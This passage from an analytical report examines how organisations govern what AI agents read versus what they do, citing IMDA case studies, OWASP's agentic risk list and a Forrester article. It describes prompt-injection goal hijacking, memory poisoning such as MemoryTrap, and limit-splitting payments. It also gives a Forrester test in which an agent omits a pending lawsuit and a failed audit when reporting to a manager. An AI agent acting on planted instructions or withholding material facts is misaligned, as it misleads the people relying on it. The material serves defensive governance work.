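Only the entries on oversight and on reviewing changes, in the last two columns, come close to addressing the problem of an archived policy. A company that treats its new risk threshold as a change in the business would review the agent at that point and might find the old file. Otherwise, the framework relies on a reviewer who happens to know the current policy.

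IMDA also gives an example of how a company might divide responsibility among four groups. Leaders decide what agents may be used for and limit the agents' access to data. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents, security teams protect them, and users follow the rules and report faults. None of the four groups is specifically assigned to approve documents or retire old ones.

One of the framework's risk factors could be falsely reassuring. It treats an agent that reads only an internal knowledge base, maintained by trusted staff, as less exposed than one that reads the open web. Restricting an agent to internal sources is a sensible protection against attackers, but the archived risk policy was in that kind of knowledge base.

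The framework does connect reading with acting in a few places. It recommends taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data can move through a system, and warns that one made-up inventory figure could result in ordering too much or too little in later steps. It also notes that a coding assistant with selected, up-to-date documentation may not need a general web search tool. In that example, better control over what the assistant reads lets a company remove a permission. But the framework never recommends making a permission depend on which version of a document the agent has read.

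### Two companies that went further

Two of the framework's case studies address keeping information up to date more directly than its general advice does. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, built an agent that fills in security questionnaires by searching old questionnaires, policies and certificates. Early in development, the agent gave inaccurate answers when it found several versions of a document, some of them expired. It also copied from a past questionnaire based on documents that had since expired. Withdrawing the expired documents wouldn't have fixed the second fault, because the questionnaire still contained information from them.

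Cyber Sierra repaired the source information without changing the agent's behaviour. It linked the documents in a graph, added version numbers and expiry dates, and used these to select only current material. A second model separately checked whether each answer matched the retrieved evidence, but an answer copied accurately from an expired certificate could still pass. This supports treating the two controls as different in kind, although the company is describing its own product and gives no error rates from before and after the repair.

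Terminal 3, which sells privacy software, put the controls on what its payroll agent reads and what it does into one document. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a signed authorisation that specifies which employee records the agent may use, the current government contribution rates, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling on the total transfer. The rates are facts and the ceiling limits an action, but both are valid for a single payroll run. An old rate can carry over into the next month only if the director enters it again, and the hardware that checks each payment would then enforce the wrong rate.

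### OWASP's list of attacks

Security specialists start from what an attacker might do. OWASP (2025), a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common software risks, drew on more than 100 experts for its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. FINOS's industry catalogue of the entries, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, includes "Unexpected Code Execution", which concerns actions, and "Memory & Context Poisoning", which concerns what an agent reads and stores. Other entries concern both, such as "Agent Goal Hijack", in which a sentence planted in something the agent reads can lead it to make a payment.

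OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), written by one of the leaders of the work on the memory entry, explains the connection. An agent keeps some of what it reads, and the stored text guides its later reasoning and actions. The article's example is MemoryTrap, a weakness that Cisco researchers found in the coding agent Claude Code. An ordinary developer workflow could leave a malicious instruction in place for later use. The writer calls this "our" research, and Cisco sells security products, but the mechanism is the one that information-flow control addresses.

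Poisoning implies that somebody has corrupted the text, and nobody corrupted the archived risk policy. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06*, a security vendor's summary of the memory entry, recommends five defences, and the policy could get past all of them:

- Checking text before storing it would have passed the policy, because it was correct at the time.
- Separating the memory of different users and customers wouldn't matter, because the policy belonged to the right company.
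- Scoring text by its provenance would rate it highly, because the company itself wrote it.
- Letting unverified entries fade would leave it in place, because somebody had verified it.
- Human review of high-risk retrievals would catch it only if the reviewer had the current policy.

A company could adapt the fourth defence by making approved policies expire too, unless their owners renew them. The protection against attackers would then become a rule about whether a policy is valid, but some policies would lapse while they are still in force.

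### Who controls what in practice

IMDA's framework contains 14 case studies from companies and public bodies, in addition to IMDA's own study of an open-source agent. Only Cyber Sierra's describes a fault caused by outdated documents. Most of the others focus on permissions, approvals, testing or secrecy. Outdated documents may still be common, since organisations volunteered the cases and described their own work. The cases are better evidence of how organisations divide responsibility than of whether the division prevents mistakes.

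Dayos, a company that automates office work, sorts its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests by itself, needs an engineer's approval for 30%, and leaves 10% to people. A request's type determines its tier, so an agent that consults an outdated access policy has the same freedom as one that consults the current policy. Dayos audits a sample of the automatic decisions every two weeks and says it can reverse any of them, but withdrawing access granted by mistake doesn't undo the disclosure of information someone has already read.

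PwC Singapore comes closer to governing both what its report-drafting agent does and what it reads. The firm updates the agent's templates when regulations or markets change, its risk team advises on the connected knowledge bases, and its development team connects only approved ones. Specialists then check each draft. But the published division of duties doesn't identify who updates the templates, and a missed update could affect every report.

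Companies have less control over agents they buy. IMDA warns that a buyer may find it hard to learn what information a third-party agent relies on, and recommends requiring disclosure or restricting the agent's use. The pharmaceutical company MSD restricts use by confining agents built into outside software to that software's own environment by default. This limits how far a mistake can spread when the buyer can't inspect the documents behind it, but doesn't prevent mistakes inside that environment.

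*Knowledge Activation* cites a study of context files that gives a single figure, 14.5%, for security and governance constraints together. The figure therefore doesn't separate a ban on publishing code from a rule about which documentation to trust. It also covers only what developers wrote for agents to read. A repository can block an action in software without mentioning it in any such file, so the other 85.5% may be under tighter control than the figure suggests, or under no control at all.

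Adding more rules to these files might not help much. *Knowledge Activation* cites one study in which context files cut agents' running time by 28%, and another in which they lowered the share of tasks completed and raised costs by more than 20%. The paper's explanation is that the files help when they are well structured, which is also its argument for the system it proposes.

According to *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, an article by the technology research firm Forrester, most enterprises control credentials, log tool calls and send risky actions to a person, but don't govern the agent's own reasoning. The article offers no survey data for "most", so this is an analyst's judgement. It may well be right, and it is consistent with IMDA's cases, but neither source shows what share of enterprises this describes.

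The article proposes five tests in which permitted steps add up to a forbidden result. One is a payment split to stay under a limit, like the purchase divided into three contracts. Some products prevent this by tying each payment to an invoice number and allowing only one per invoice, which doesn't require knowing the agent's plan. In another, an agent reads 200 customer records one at a time, each with permission, and compiles a database that no single employee may export.

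In a third test, a procurement manager decides whether to approve a vendor. The agent reports the vendor's low price, fast delivery and existing relationship with the company, but omits a pending lawsuit and a failed quality audit, and the manager approves. The approval step works as designed, and the fault lies in the information the manager received. Forrester concludes that companies should verify that such information is complete, which extends knowledge governance from what the agent reads to what it passes on.

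None of the five tests includes an outdated document. The six types of product the article reviews control the agent's plans, tools, permissions or behaviour, but none manages the documents the agent reads.
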